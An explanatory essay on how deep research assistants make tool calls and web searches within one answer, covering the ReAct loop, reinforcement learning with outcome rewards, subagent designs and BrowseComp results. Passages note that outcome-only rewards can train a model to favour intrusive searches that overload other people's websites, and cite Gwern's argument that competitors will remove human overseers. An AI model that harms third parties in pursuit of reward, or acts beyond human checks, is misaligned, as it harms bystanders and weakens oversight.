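# Tool Calls and Web Research Inside a Single AI Answer

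## From a single reply to a research run

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, following patterns in the very large body of writing its developers trained it on. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on language models. In the simplest case, a person types a question and the model writes a reply. Since the end of 2024, companies have also sold a slower kind of reply, in which the model searches the web, opens pages, runs small programs on what it finds, searches again, and after some minutes delivers a report with citations.

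The user still types a question and gets text back, but what happens in between has changed. This change interests people who study AI safety because many of them distinguish systems that only answer questions from systems that act in the world, and expect the first kind to be easier to control. A model that makes eighty web searches to answer one question doesn't fit clearly into either category.

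### One question, three ways of answering it

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the safety document for the company's research product, includes a sample question about how much rain fell on average in July 2023 across California, Washington and Oregon combined.

A model can answer a question about rainfall in August 2023 from its training alone, without consulting a rainfall table. It either gives a number that may be wrong or replies that it doesn't have the figure. If its training text ends before August 2023, that text can't include the figure. The reply takes seconds, and its fluency is no guide to whether the number is right.

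The assistant can also make one automatic search. Software sends a query to a search engine and places the results in the model's input, and the model writes its reply from them. OpenAI describes ordinary ChatGPT search this way, as a means of finding current events and niche details beyond the model's training knowledge. This works well when one page contains the whole answer. The rain question is harder because the search might return a page on Oregon, a national summary and a news story about drought, and the model would have to answer from those alone.

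The third way is a research run, in which the model decides what to look up next. OpenAI prints only the question, but a run on it might go like this. The model writes that it needs a total for each of three states. It searches for one, opens a climate page that has two of the three figures, and searches again for the third. Then it has to decide what "taken together" means. California makes up about half of the combined area, but a plain average would give it only a third of the weight, so the result would be too high if California was the driest state. The model looks up the three areas, writes a few lines of code to compute a weighted average, and then writes the answer, with links.

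Nobody set that sequence in advance. With one automatic search, a programmer has fixed the order of query, results and reply. In a research run, each result affects the next step, and the model also decides when it has enough to stop. A table in Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, a page of developer documentation, contrasts a standard model, which generates and then outputs, with the research system, which plans, searches, reads and iterates before it outputs anything. According to Google, the system determines for itself how much searching and reading a prompt requires.

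In practice, the three ways overlap. *Deep research para executivos* (2026), a guide in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, describes the ordinary chatbot reply as using one quick search or none, with the user not necessarily choosing which. But an ordinary reply for which the model made four searches, each based on the results of the one before, is already a small research run, whatever the mode is called in the interface.

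### The terms

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it gives its answer. OpenAI counts o1 as its first. In the rain example, this reasoning would include the remark that California needs more weight than the other two states. The user may never see the full reasoning. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's product, for example, a second, smaller model summarized it for display.

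A *tool call* is a request that the model writes and other software carries out, returning the result to the model. The model itself produces only text, so a line such as "search: Oregon precipitation July 2023" becomes a search only when a program reads it and sends the query. OpenAI lists searching, clicking, scrolling and interpreting files as the core browsing skills of its 2025 product, and it also lists Python, a programming language, for calculations and graphs. The Python code ran in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, without its own internet access. So even in this early version, some tool calls reached other people's websites, while others stayed on OpenAI's machines.

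A *research run* is everything a system does between receiving a question and delivering the answer. Google estimates that its standard research system might make about 80 searches for a typical query, take in 250,000 tokens and put out 60,000, at a cost of one to three dollars. (A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one.) The larger version might make up to 160 searches and take in 900,000 tokens. Google expects 50 to 70% of the input to be cached, which means the system has processed that text before and can reuse it, so the standard system would take in roughly 75,000 to 125,000 tokens of new material. Most runs should finish within 20 minutes, and Google sets the limit at 60. Eighty searches in 20 minutes is one every 15 seconds, so few users would probably check each one as it goes out.

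A *subagent* is another copy of a model that the main model starts and gives part of the task. For the rain question, a separate subagent could research each state. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe a similar feature added on 16 October 2026 to GPT-6 Pro, the version of ChatGPT for higher-paying subscribers. Several agents can work on different parts of a task in parallel, and the user can open a completed part to see what each agent did.

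A *deep research product* is a commercial feature that carries out a research run of minutes or longer and delivers a cited report. Google and OpenAI call theirs Deep Research, which is now the common name for the category. Anthropic and Perplexity, which began with an AI search engine, call theirs Research.

### The products, 2024 to 2026

Google came first. According to 9to5Google, it previewed Gemini Deep Research in August 2024 and launched it that December, initially on Gemini 1.5 Pro and for paying subscribers. In a demonstration Google gave Engadget, reported in *Google's Gemini Deep Research tool is here*, a product manager asked for scholarship programmes for students who want to go into public service. The product was meant for questions like this, which no single page answers but a person could research in an afternoon.

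OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025 with a product it announced in *Introducing deep research* (2025). The company said a report would take 5 to 30 minutes, during which the user could step away and wait for a notification. The product ran on a version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had not yet released, trained on tasks that required a browser and Python. At launch, only subscribers to the most expensive plan had access, with up to 100 queries a month. By the end of April, people with free accounts could run five queries a month on a lighter version that used a smaller model, o4-mini.

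In July 2025 OpenAI also put deep research into ChatGPT agent, a mode with a visual browser. In the next large revision, in February 2026, OpenAI let users connect other apps, restrict searches to sites they trust and interrupt a run in progress. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* reported that the revision also replaced o3 and o4-mini with GPT-5.2. OpenAI has since stopped tying the product to one model. According to its help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the feature runs on the company's latest models, with older ones available on request.

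Google had meanwhile opened its system to outside software developers in December 2025, so that companies could start research runs from their own programs. On 21 April 2026 it replaced that version with two, both running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Haas and Tadepalli (2026) explain in *Deep Research Max* that plain Deep Research is for cases where somebody is waiting, while Deep Research Max is for thoroughness. Their example for Max is a job that starts automatically every night and has due diligence reports ready for a team of analysts by morning. Google's documentation still listed both versions in November 2026.

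By late 2026 the main research tools for ordinary users were those in ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity. According to Exame, a magazine that compares the four, the usual wait is between a few minutes and half an hour. When Perplexity launched its version, it claimed that most queries took two to four minutes. All four work in much the same way and differ mainly in what they can read besides the web. Gemini can include the user's Gmail and Drive with permission, and Claude can draw on email, calendar and documents through Google Workspace.

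Two developments have made research runs harder to distinguish from ordinary replies. First, ordinary models have become good at searching on their own. *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents*, The Decoder's report on the April launch, noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was strong at autonomous web search although OpenAI had not tuned it for deep research. Second, since 7 October 2026, GPT-6 has been able to begin its answer in a normal chat while still using tools and add findings as they come in, so a user can get a research run without asking for one.

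The other is that the output no longer has to be text. In September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* announced deep research for ChatGPT Work and Codex, the parts of ChatGPT for carrying out tasks and for programming. Users there could ask for the findings as a document, presentation, spreadsheet or small website. The late-October edition of the notes no longer includes that entry, so it is unclear how far the rollout went. In the ordinary chat product, the result is still a report.

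### What the developers call them

OpenAI's February 2025 launch post introduces deep research, which returns a written report, as "a new agentic capability" and as the company's next agent, one that can do work for the user independently. The system card also uses the phrase "agentic capability", but this agreement means little, because the card's opening sentence is nearly word for word that of the launch post and may simply have been copied from it.

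The launch post is also less consistent on this point than its first lines suggest. Towards the end, OpenAI describes deep research alongside Operator, another of its products, which used a web browser to carry out tasks. It says deep research performs "asynchronous online investigation", while Operator "can take real-world action". This is the old distinction between finding things out and doing things, with deep research limited to finding things out. OpenAI's 2026 help page makes a similar distinction. Deep research can read from the apps a user has connected, but it does not use their write actions, which would change something in those apps.

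Google gives more of a reason for using the word "agent". Its documentation describes Deep Research as "an agent, not just a model" because a normal chat request leads to one output, whereas a research request starts a loop of planning, searching, reading and reasoning. By that reasoning, the form of the output doesn't matter. But Google's usage is also inconsistent. Haas and Tadepalli call both April products autonomous research agents, then write that support for arbitrary tools turns Deep Research "from a web searcher into an autonomous agent", which suggests that a system that only searched the web was not quite an agent.

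All of this comes from companies with products to sell, at a time when the word "agent" helped sell them. The labels are therefore weak evidence about what the systems are, but they do show that the developers saw no contradiction in calling a system an agent when all it produces is a report.

The same companies now also sell agents in a much stronger sense of the word. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents that each have a cloud computer, take a goal from the user and keep working on it between conversations. Anthropic's Claude Duet and Perplexity's Teammates followed within weeks. The Free Press Journal's *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work* lists running advertising campaigns and investigating technical alerts among the sample jobs for Teammates. A system that looks up rainfall seems to be only answering a question when compared with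 one that runs an advertising campaign.

Perhaps it is. The person who asked about three states wanted a number, got one with some links, and changed nothing in the world by asking. But the model chose every search, other people's computers had to respond, and the user saw few or none of the searches before they were sent. Does it matter that dozens of actions came between the request and the answer, if the user asked for text and got text?

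## How a reasoning model researches inside one response

A research run looks like one long answer to the person waiting for it, but the model writes a series of short pieces of text, and other software performs a task after most of them. Whether this counts as answering or acting depends partly on how the pieces fit together and partly on what the developer rewarded during training.

### The loop

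Throughout a run, the model works from a single text called the context, which contains the question, the developer's instructions, everything the model has written so far and every tool result. The model adds to this text by writing some reasoning, then either a tool call or the final answer. After a tool call, the model pauses while software carries out the request and adds the result to the end of the context. The model then continues from there. The run ends when the model writes its answer. Developers usually also set a limit on calls, tokens or minutes, and the run ends when it reaches that limit, even if the model hasn't finished.

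The model carries only the text in its context from one pass to the next. At the tenth step, it can use a figure from the third page only if that page, or the model's notes on it, is still in the context.

The loop got its usual form from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, a name that stands for reasoning and acting. Researchers had mostly studied the two apart. Some prompted models to reason in writing, with no access to anything outside. Others had models issue actions without writing down any reasons, and WebGPT, a system from 2021, already answered questions by using the web. Yao and colleagues alternated the two, so that the model wrote a thought, took an action, received an observation (whatever came back) and then wrote another thought. They describe the context at step $t$ as

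$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ an action. The model is a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, meaning that it assigns a probability to every possible next action given the context so far. Ordinarily the actions come from a set $\mathcal{A}$ of things the model can do in some environment, such as running a search. Yao and colleagues enlarge this set to $\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is everything the model could write in language. A thought therefore counts as an action too, but it produces no observation and changes only the context, which becomes $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$.

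In the question-answering tests, the model could search for a Wikipedia entry, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer. The scheme counts all three as actions, even giving the answer. This is a mathematical convention and doesn't show that the system is an agent in any worrying sense. But the scheme does usefully distinguish thoughts, which stay inside the context, from searches, which reach outside it.

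Yao and colleagues did no training for their main results. They showed an existing Google model, PaLM-540B, a few human-written runs, six for one test and three for another. They capped the model's own runs at seven steps for the first test and five for the second, because longer runs brought no improvement. In a sample of failed runs, they attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, including a failure specific to the loop, in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% failed because the search returned nothing useful.

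There is some dispute about why the method worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) examined it on tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, and traced the gains to how closely the handwritten examples resembled the task, not to alternating thoughts with actions. This objection carries less weight for the research models described below, which learned the loop through training rather than from examples in a prompt. Still, it is a reason to credit *ReAct* with the form of the loop but to be more careful about explaining why it worked.

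### A worked example

The following example run uses an invented town, documents and figures. The user asks whether the Port Ellery ferry cost its county more per passenger in 2024 than in 2014, after adjusting for inflation.

1. The model reasons that it needs the county's subsidy and the number of passengers for each year, and a price index. It searches for the ferry's subsidy and gets the county's budget page, a tourism site and a news story about a new boat.
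2. It opens the 2024 budget, which lists a subsidy of 2.34 million dollars and 180,000 passengers.
3. It opens the county's archive to find the same page for 2014. The archive starts in 2017.
4. The model changes its plan. A state auditor may have looked at the ferries at about the right time, it reasons, and an audit would contain the older figures. It searches for one and finds a state review from 2016.
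5. It opens the review. In 2014 the county spent 1.5 million dollars and the ferry carried 150,000 people.
6. It searches for consumer prices and gets an index that rose by 32.5% over the ten years.
7. It writes a few lines of Python. The 2014 subsidy comes to 10 dollars a passenger, or 13.25 dollars in 2024 prices. The 2024 subsidy comes to 13 dollars, so the ferry seems to have become slightly cheaper.
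8. The gap is only 25 cents, and the model notices that it has compared money spent in 2014 with money budgeted in 2024. It opens the county's 2024 accounts and finds that the county actually spent 2.52 million dollars, which is 14 dollars a passenger.

The model then writes that the cost per passenger rose by about 6% after inflation, adds its links and stops.

If the model had stopped after the seventh call, it would have given the opposite answer, with links that looked just as good. Even after eight calls, it hadn't checked whether the state and the county count passengers in the same way. The loop has no separate test for whether the evidence is sufficient. It ends when the model writes an answer instead of another tool call.

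Real runs are messier, as shown by one that OpenAI partly printed in its February 2025 launch post. The model had to find a 2012 conference article in the journal *Scientific Reports* that did not mention plasmons and name the nano-compound studied in it. OpenAI printed nineteen searches and page visits and hid the rest to avoid giving away the answer to a benchmark question. The model had trouble reading some of the journal's pages and tried other searches. It worked out that the articles came from a spring meeting of the European Materials Research Society, went to one author's laboratory website, and then searched again with narrower terms. It was still listing candidates at the nineteenth step.

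### How models learn to search

A developer can write the sequence of steps by hand or train a model to produce a good one itself. Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led OpenAI's deep research product, compared the two approaches in a Sequoia Capital podcast episode, *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. Tobin had earlier worked at a startup that built agents by hand. A person drew a graph of operations, and a language model made the choices at some of its points. He said this produced a working prototype quickly but broke down in real use, because nobody could anticipate every situation and the models hadn't been trained to make those particular choices. Fulford added that nobody can predict many of the steps in research, so she didn't think any script could be as flexible as a model that reacts to what it finds.

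OpenAI therefore used end-to-end reinforcement learning, which trains the model on the whole run from question to answer. The developer gives the model a task, lets it search and reason to the end, grades the result, and adjusts the model to make what it did in high-scoring runs more likely. OpenAI built new sets of browsing tasks for this, some with a known correct answer and others open-ended, with a rubric listing what a good response should contain. Another model graded the responses against the answers or rubrics, reasoning in writing before it gave a grade. According to OpenAI, the model learned to plan and backtrack through this training.

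Tobin said that probably the first lesson of machine learning is that "you get what you optimize for". He meant this as advice to optimize directly for the outcome you want. It also means there is no particular reason to expect good results on anything the developer leaves out of the score. Tobin seems to have had something like this in mind when he said that people should write hard rules in code, such as a rule that the model must not touch a certain database.

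OpenAI describes its training in words only. For the mathematics there is an open experiment by Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, who trained two small models to use a search engine. In simplified notation, training makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \bar{r}(\theta) - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The model in training, $\pi_\theta$, receives a question $x$ and produces a run $y$, which includes the search results and earns a reward $r_\phi(x,y)$. The first term, $\bar{r}(\theta)$, is the average of that reward over many questions and runs. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it was at the start. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' writing differs, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of difference. Without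 such a penalty, a model can learn to produce strange text that happens to score well.

The reward itself is very plain:

$$r_\phi(x,y) = \mathrm{EM}(a_{\mathrm{pred}}, a_{\mathrm{gold}})$$

EM stands for exact match. A run scores 1 if its final answer $a_{\mathrm{pred}}$ matches the correct answer $a_{\mathrm{gold}}$, and 0 otherwise. Jin and colleagues deliberately added no points for good formatting or good searching.

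The search results sit in the middle of the run, but the model did not write them. Ordinary training would adjust the model as if it had, so the model would partly be learning to produce search results itself. Jin and colleagues therefore mark each token with an indicator $I(y_t)$, which is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if the search engine returned it, and leave every token marked 0 out of the calculation.

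The adjustment works by comparison. In one of the two algorithms that Jin and colleagues use, called GRPO, the model makes several runs at the same question. Suppose it makes five and two end in the right answer. The average reward is 0.4. The two successful runs scored 0.6 above the average, so training makes what the model wrote in them more likely. The other three scored 0.4 below it, so training makes what the model wrote in them less likely. (The other algorithm, PPO, replaces the group average with a learned estimate of the reward to expect.)

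The models had very little other guidance. The instructions told them to reason after every new piece of information and allowed them to search as often as they wanted, although the software stopped them after a fixed number of actions. If a model wrote neither a valid search nor an answer, the software inserted a sentence, written as if by the model, saying that its action was wrong and it should think again. This was enough for the models to learn to search repeatedly and get clearly better at answering. *ReSearch* (2025), published in the same month, likewise trained models to search without examples of reasoning steps to imitate.

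### What the reward leaves out

Suppose the question in the ferry example were part of a training set, with "it cost more" as the correct answer. The run that checked the accounts scores 1 and the run that stopped one step earlier scores 0, so training favours checking. But a run also scores 1 if it guesses "more" without looking anything up, opens forty useless pages before the right one, or sends the county's website so many requests that the site stops working for everybody else.

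When the reward depends only on the final answer, training makes each step in a run more or less likely according to how the run ended. A careful search and an intrusive one get the same credit if both lead to the right answer, and if the intrusive search succeeds more often, training will favour it. Search-R1 also constrains the steps in two ways, but neither distinguishes good steps from bad ones. The drift penalty discourages any departure from the reference model, and the action limit caps the number of steps.

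A developer who cares about the steps has to add a term for them. In the simplest version, the reward becomes

$$r'(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \lambda\, c(y)$$

where $c(y)$ counts whatever the developer wants less of, and $\lambda$ is the price of each instance. The formula is easy to write, but somebody has to decide what goes into $c(y)$ and find a way of detecting it automatically across a very large number of runs. The number of tool calls is easy to count. Harm to a stranger's website usually isn't, because the evidence of it is mostly on the stranger's side.

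Some developers do add such terms. In *SearchArt*, Huawei Cloud's post-training team (2026) criticizes earlier work for concentrating on final answers, and rewards both the outcome and the process. The team attributes inefficient searching, unsupported reasoning and answering before there is enough evidence to weak supervision. These faults make the answer worse or the run more expensive, but none of them concerns people outside the conversation. A process reward designed to fix them would protect those people only by accident.

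OpenAI also trained its 2025 research model on safety data, some of it new and specific to browsing, so we can't conclude from Search-R1 that commercial models get no training in how to behave while they search. But the task grading that OpenAI describes applies to the model's responses, and there is no mention in the system card of a separate score for the steps.

### Keeping a long run going

Every tool result makes the context longer, and the model has to process the context again on each pass. If each result adds 3,000 tokens, the context holds 30,000 after ten calls, but by then the model has processed a total of 165,000 (3,000, then 6,000, then 9,000 and so on). Caching reduces the computation for the repeated part, but cached tokens still count toward the model's maximum context length.

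One remedy is to replace older parts of the context with a summary, or to shorten material before adding it. In *W&D* (2026), the page-reading tool takes a web address and a question, gives the whole page to a second language model, and passes the main model only what the second one extracted. *Deep Research*, a survey of such systems by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), treats managing this memory, including deliberate forgetting, as one of four basic components, along with planning queries, acquiring information and writing the answer.

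Summaries save space, but the main model can't detect what they omit. In the ferry run, the model made its eighth call because the results showed that one figure came from a budget. A summary containing only "2024 subsidy: 2.34 million dollars" would have been accurate, but the model would have stopped with the wrong answer.

Making several tool calls at once also helps. *W&D* has models issue a set number of calls together in one step, while the basic loop issues them one at a time. But Shi and colleagues point out that planning everything in parallel assumes the sub-questions don't depend on each other. The model in the example could have looked up the 2024 budget and the price index together, but it could not have known to look for a state review until it found that the county archive was too short.

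In a newer method, which Perplexity proposed as Search as Code, the model writes a small program that makes many searches, opens pages, removes duplicates and returns only selected results. *OpenSAC* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents an open version and compares it with the ordinary web search in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using GPT-5.6 Luna for both. One task asked for six monthly labour statistics for four southern US states over half a year. Codex ran a batch of searches for the statistical series, looked at the sources, and then wrote a program that fetched the data from two government-related databases and sorted it into a 24-row table.

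The programs cut the average time per task by about 30% on both benchmarks. Token use fell by 38% on the first, where accuracy rose slightly, and by 14% on the second, where accuracy fell slightly. The second benchmark, which asks for large tables of information, still took an average of 4.7 million tokens per task, counting text again each time the model reread it. Each task was run only once, so small differences in accuracy mean little, but the reduction in time was large and similar on both benchmarks.

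Search as Code also lets more happen between the model's decisions. In the basic loop, the model sees each result before it makes another request, whereas a program can send dozens of requests before the model sees any results. But the program is also a readable record of what the model set out to do, which Liu and colleagues present as one of the method's advantages.

### Anthropic's lead agent and subagents

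Subagents address the same shortage of space by giving each part of the work its own context. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how Claude's Research feature did this as of June 2025. A lead agent reads the question, plans the work and saves the plan to a separate memory, because the system truncates the context once it passes 200,000 tokens and could cut the plan. It then starts three to five subagents at a time and gives each one an objective, a format for its results, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. Each subagent searches independently, often making three or more tool calls at once, and returns a condensed result. The lead agent combines the results and decides whether it needs another round. When it has enough, a separate citation agent finds the place in the sources that supports each claim in the report.

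This works best for questions that split into many independent parts. Anthropic gives the example of naming all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A single agent, searching slowly one step at a time, failed to find the answer, while the system with subagents succeeded. On Anthropic's internal research test, a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 with subagents on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone.

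Single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and systems with several agents used about fifteen times as many. In Anthropic's analysis of results on BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, the number of tokens a system used statistically explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%.

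A system with subagents uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, and Anthropic writes that such systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens. Part of the 90.2% gain may come from the extra tokens, so a fair test of the design would give both systems the same number. More effort on a particular question also doesn't necessarily make a right answer more likely. *SearchSwarm* (2026), which also uses a main agent with subagents, found that on BrowseComp the questions it answered correctly mostly took three to five calls to subagents, while those it got wrong often took far more, probably because hard questions lead to both more searching and more mistakes.

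Early versions of Anthropic's research system had trouble judging how much effort a question deserved. Some started 50 subagents for a simple query or searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. When the lead agent gave the vague instruction "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic addressed this by adding guidelines to the prompts. A simple fact should take one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research more than ten subagents.

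The lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish and could not redirect one that was already running. When users complained that the system had missed obvious information, Anthropic's engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was a bad query, a poor choice of source or a broken tool until they added full tracing of the runs. A user with only the finished report therefore has little chance of reconstructing what happened in a run.

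### How many steps a question takes

The number of tool calls varies widely, and set limits often explain much of the difference. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) allowed at most 15 tool calls per question for each of three systems, one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two on the open models DR Tulu and Tongyi. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained its report writers with a limit of ten rounds of five calls each, or 50 in total. Google's estimate of 80 to 160 searches is well above both limits. Under Anthropic's guidelines, complex research with more than ten subagents would exceed 100 calls if each subagent made ten.

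A model with tools may research one question and reply to the next without using them. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) gave tool-using models 1,969 unsolved questions from biomedical research. The model that searched most, GLM-5.1, averaged 12.6 tool calls per question. DeepSeek-V4 attempted nearly every question, but in 31% of cases it answered from memory without calling a tool. On a harder subset of the questions, both models made no tool calls more than 60% of the time, and either declined to answer or answered from memory.

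The kind of question also affects how much a model searches, though not in the same direction for every model. In *SAGE* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 models and DR Tulu searched less on open-ended questions than on short factual ones, while OpenAI's GPT-5 searched more. On the short questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash made nearly twice as many searches as GPT-5 but did considerably worse.

Sometimes a model reaches a limit before it decides to stop researching. Subagents in *SearchSwarm* were limited to 50 turns, and on BrowseComp the distribution of turns used has a marked peak at exactly 50. Many subagents were evidently cut off before they had finished, and the main agent had to work with what they had found.

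The number of sources in a finished report is a poor guide to how much the model read. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, collected reports from seven systems. QUEST, an open research agent, drew on roughly ten documents per report, and Gemini Deep Research drew on two to five times as many as GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol did with ordinary web search. They also found that Luna had opened 19% of the pages it cited. For the rest, it presumably relied on the short extracts shown in search results, but those citations look the same as the others in the finished report.

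## Whether searching and browsing make answers better

A research run costs many times more than an ordinary reply, so developers and users need a reason to use one, and the obvious reason is that the answers are better. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern argues that better answers will push developers who only wanted a system that answers questions into building one that acts. The essay relies mostly on machine-learning research from the 2010s, but research products are now a good test of its argument.

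### Gwern's two arguments

Gwern distinguishes Tool AIs, which only compute and report, from Agent AIs, which also take actions. He gives two reasons to expect Agent AIs to win, and they are easy to confuse.

One is economic. If a person has to approve and carry out whatever the system recommends, that person sets the pace. Suppose the human part takes a share $h$ of the total time, and the machine's part becomes $k$ times faster. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the whole process speeds up by

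$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

which can never exceed $1/h$. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, so the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, however good its algorithm gets. Competitors who remove the overseer will beat it. This argument works even if both kinds of system give equally good answers. It concerns what happens after the answer, which a deep research product still leaves to the reader.

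The other argument is about the answers themselves:

1. A system that chooses its own data, computations and experiments answers better than one that can't.
2. Users and developers prefer better answers.
3. So developers will give actions to systems that they built only to answer.

Gwern offers a short proof related to the first premise. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do anything a tool can. If $\Pi_T$ is the set of strategies open to the tool, $\Pi_A$ the larger set open to the agent, and $Q$ the expected quality of the answer, then

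$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_A} Q(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_T} Q(\pi)$$

The proof is correct but weak. The two sides may be equal, so it doesn't show that acting ever helps. It also compares the best possible strategies, which a trained model may not have found. Gwern concedes this, adding that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting.

An example from statistics supports the view that searching and browsing help. An engineer wants to find the load at which a beam breaks, to within a fraction $\epsilon$ of the possible range. If she fixes all her tests in advance, she needs about $1/\epsilon$ of them. If she picks each load after seeing the last result, she can halve the range every time and needs only about $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$. For a precision of one part in a thousand, that is ten tests instead of a thousand. A research run has the same advantage over a single automatic search,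 because it can choose each search after seeing the earlier results.

But Gwern uses "action" very broadly. His list includes which parts of an input a neural network attends to, how long it computes, which examples it trains on and how its designers choose its architecture. Most of these happen entirely on the developer's own machines. So the first premise could be true in his sense and lead only to systems that think longer. For research runs, we need to know whether requests to other people's computers improve the answers.

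### BrowseComp

The usual test is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025. Its 1,266 questions are hard to answer and easy to check, because their writers worked backwards from the answer. In one published example, the task is to name a fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, has a backstory involving selfless ascetics, is known for his humour, and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and 1980s. The answer is Plastic Man. Checking that name against the clues takes a few minutes, but finding it means sorting through a great many comic characters. Each question has one short answer, and a model usually grades responses against it.

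By late 2025, systems could answer about half to two-thirds of the questions. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a table of collected scores dated November 2025, lists OpenAI's deep research at 51.5%, its o3 model at 49.7% and ChatGPT agent at 68.9%. In a later study, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), people using only web search solved 30% of the questions, and they had to spend at least two hours on a question before they could give up.

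Scores have since passed 90%. The table below combines results from OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, with results from Steel.dev, a leaderboard that records how each developer ran the test. It also includes one independent measurement.

| System | Set-up | Score | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Several agents | 93.3% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Four agents in parallel | 92.2% | OpenAI |
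| GPT-6 Astra | Best result at any effort setting | 91.5% | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3 | Context compacted at 300,000 tokens | 91.2% | Moonshot AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | One agent with search, page fetching and code, up to 10 million tokens | 90.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Search extracts only, up to 25 search turns | 89.0% | OpenRouter |

Score differences of a point or two mean little here, because the harness (the software around the model, including its tools and limits) can affect scores more than the model does. OpenAI reported 82.7% for GPT-5.4, but the same model scored 72.1% in the plainer harness used in *LiveBrowseComp*.

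A ranking of models also doesn't isolate the effect of searching, which requires keeping the model fixed and changing how much it may search. OpenRouter, which sells access to many models and search engines, did this in its *BrowseComp*. Claude Opus 5 answered 35.8% of the questions with one search turn, 66.5% with up to five, and 89.0% with up to 25. With the same search engine, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 46.3% to 65.2% to 82.4%. Smaller models also improved at each step.

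This is good evidence for the first premise, though the results at the lowest turn limits call for some caution. In the Plastic Man example, the model used its one turn on two broad searches, and the run ended before it gave an answer, which counts as wrong. Some of the improvement from one turn to five may therefore come from more runs being able to finish. The improvement from five to 25 is harder to explain that way.

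### More searching or more computing

Every extra search also gives the model more text to process and another chance to reason, so the gain might come from the extra computation. Anthropic found that token use statistically explained most of the variance in BrowseComp results, which fits this explanation. If computation accounted for all of the gain, a developer could get the same improvement by letting a model think for longer without tools.

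Several results suggest that a model can do well at web research without long written reasoning. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84% on BrowseComp with reasoning turned off, and The Decoder noted that, according to the company, the model did better that way than at high reasoning intensity. It still used a lot of computation to search and read.

Processing more text doesn't reliably help either. Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026), in *HyperBrowseComp*, ran Gemini 3.7 Flash on 423 difficult questions, once with Google's built-in search and once with an outside search service called Exa. Recorded token use rose from 14 million with Google's search to 664 million with Exa, while accuracy fell from 31.7% to 22.2%. (The Google count may leave out text that its search processes internally.) GPT-5.6 Sol also used far more tokens with Exa, but its accuracy rose from 19.2% to 26.7%.

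More steps can also be wasteful. MiroMind (2026), a company that builds research agents, claims that a component that checks each intermediate decision cut the number of steps on hard BrowseComp questions by about 82% and raised accuracy by 26.4 points. These figures come from a press release and deserve some caution, but if they hold up, many of the actions in an ordinary run contribute nothing to the answer.

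Computation can't supply a fact that the model never learned. To see how much that matters, we need questions whose answers weren't in its training data.

### Answers the model already knew

Models can answer many BrowseComp questions from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* first tested models without any tools, giving each four attempts per question. MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of BrowseComp questions right at least once, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 20.4%. Search added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek, so the model that could answer more from memory gained less from the web.

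This suggests that, during a research run, the model may guess an answer from memory and use the web to confirm it. The study found some support for this by tracing where queries came from. In every model examined, more than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and the share grew as the run went on. When a search returned evidence for the correct answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

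In another test, the models could search a stored collection of documents, but the experimenters had removed every document that supported the right answer, leaving only irrelevant or misleading ones. All six models did worse than they had with no tools. The average score fell from 26.1% to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

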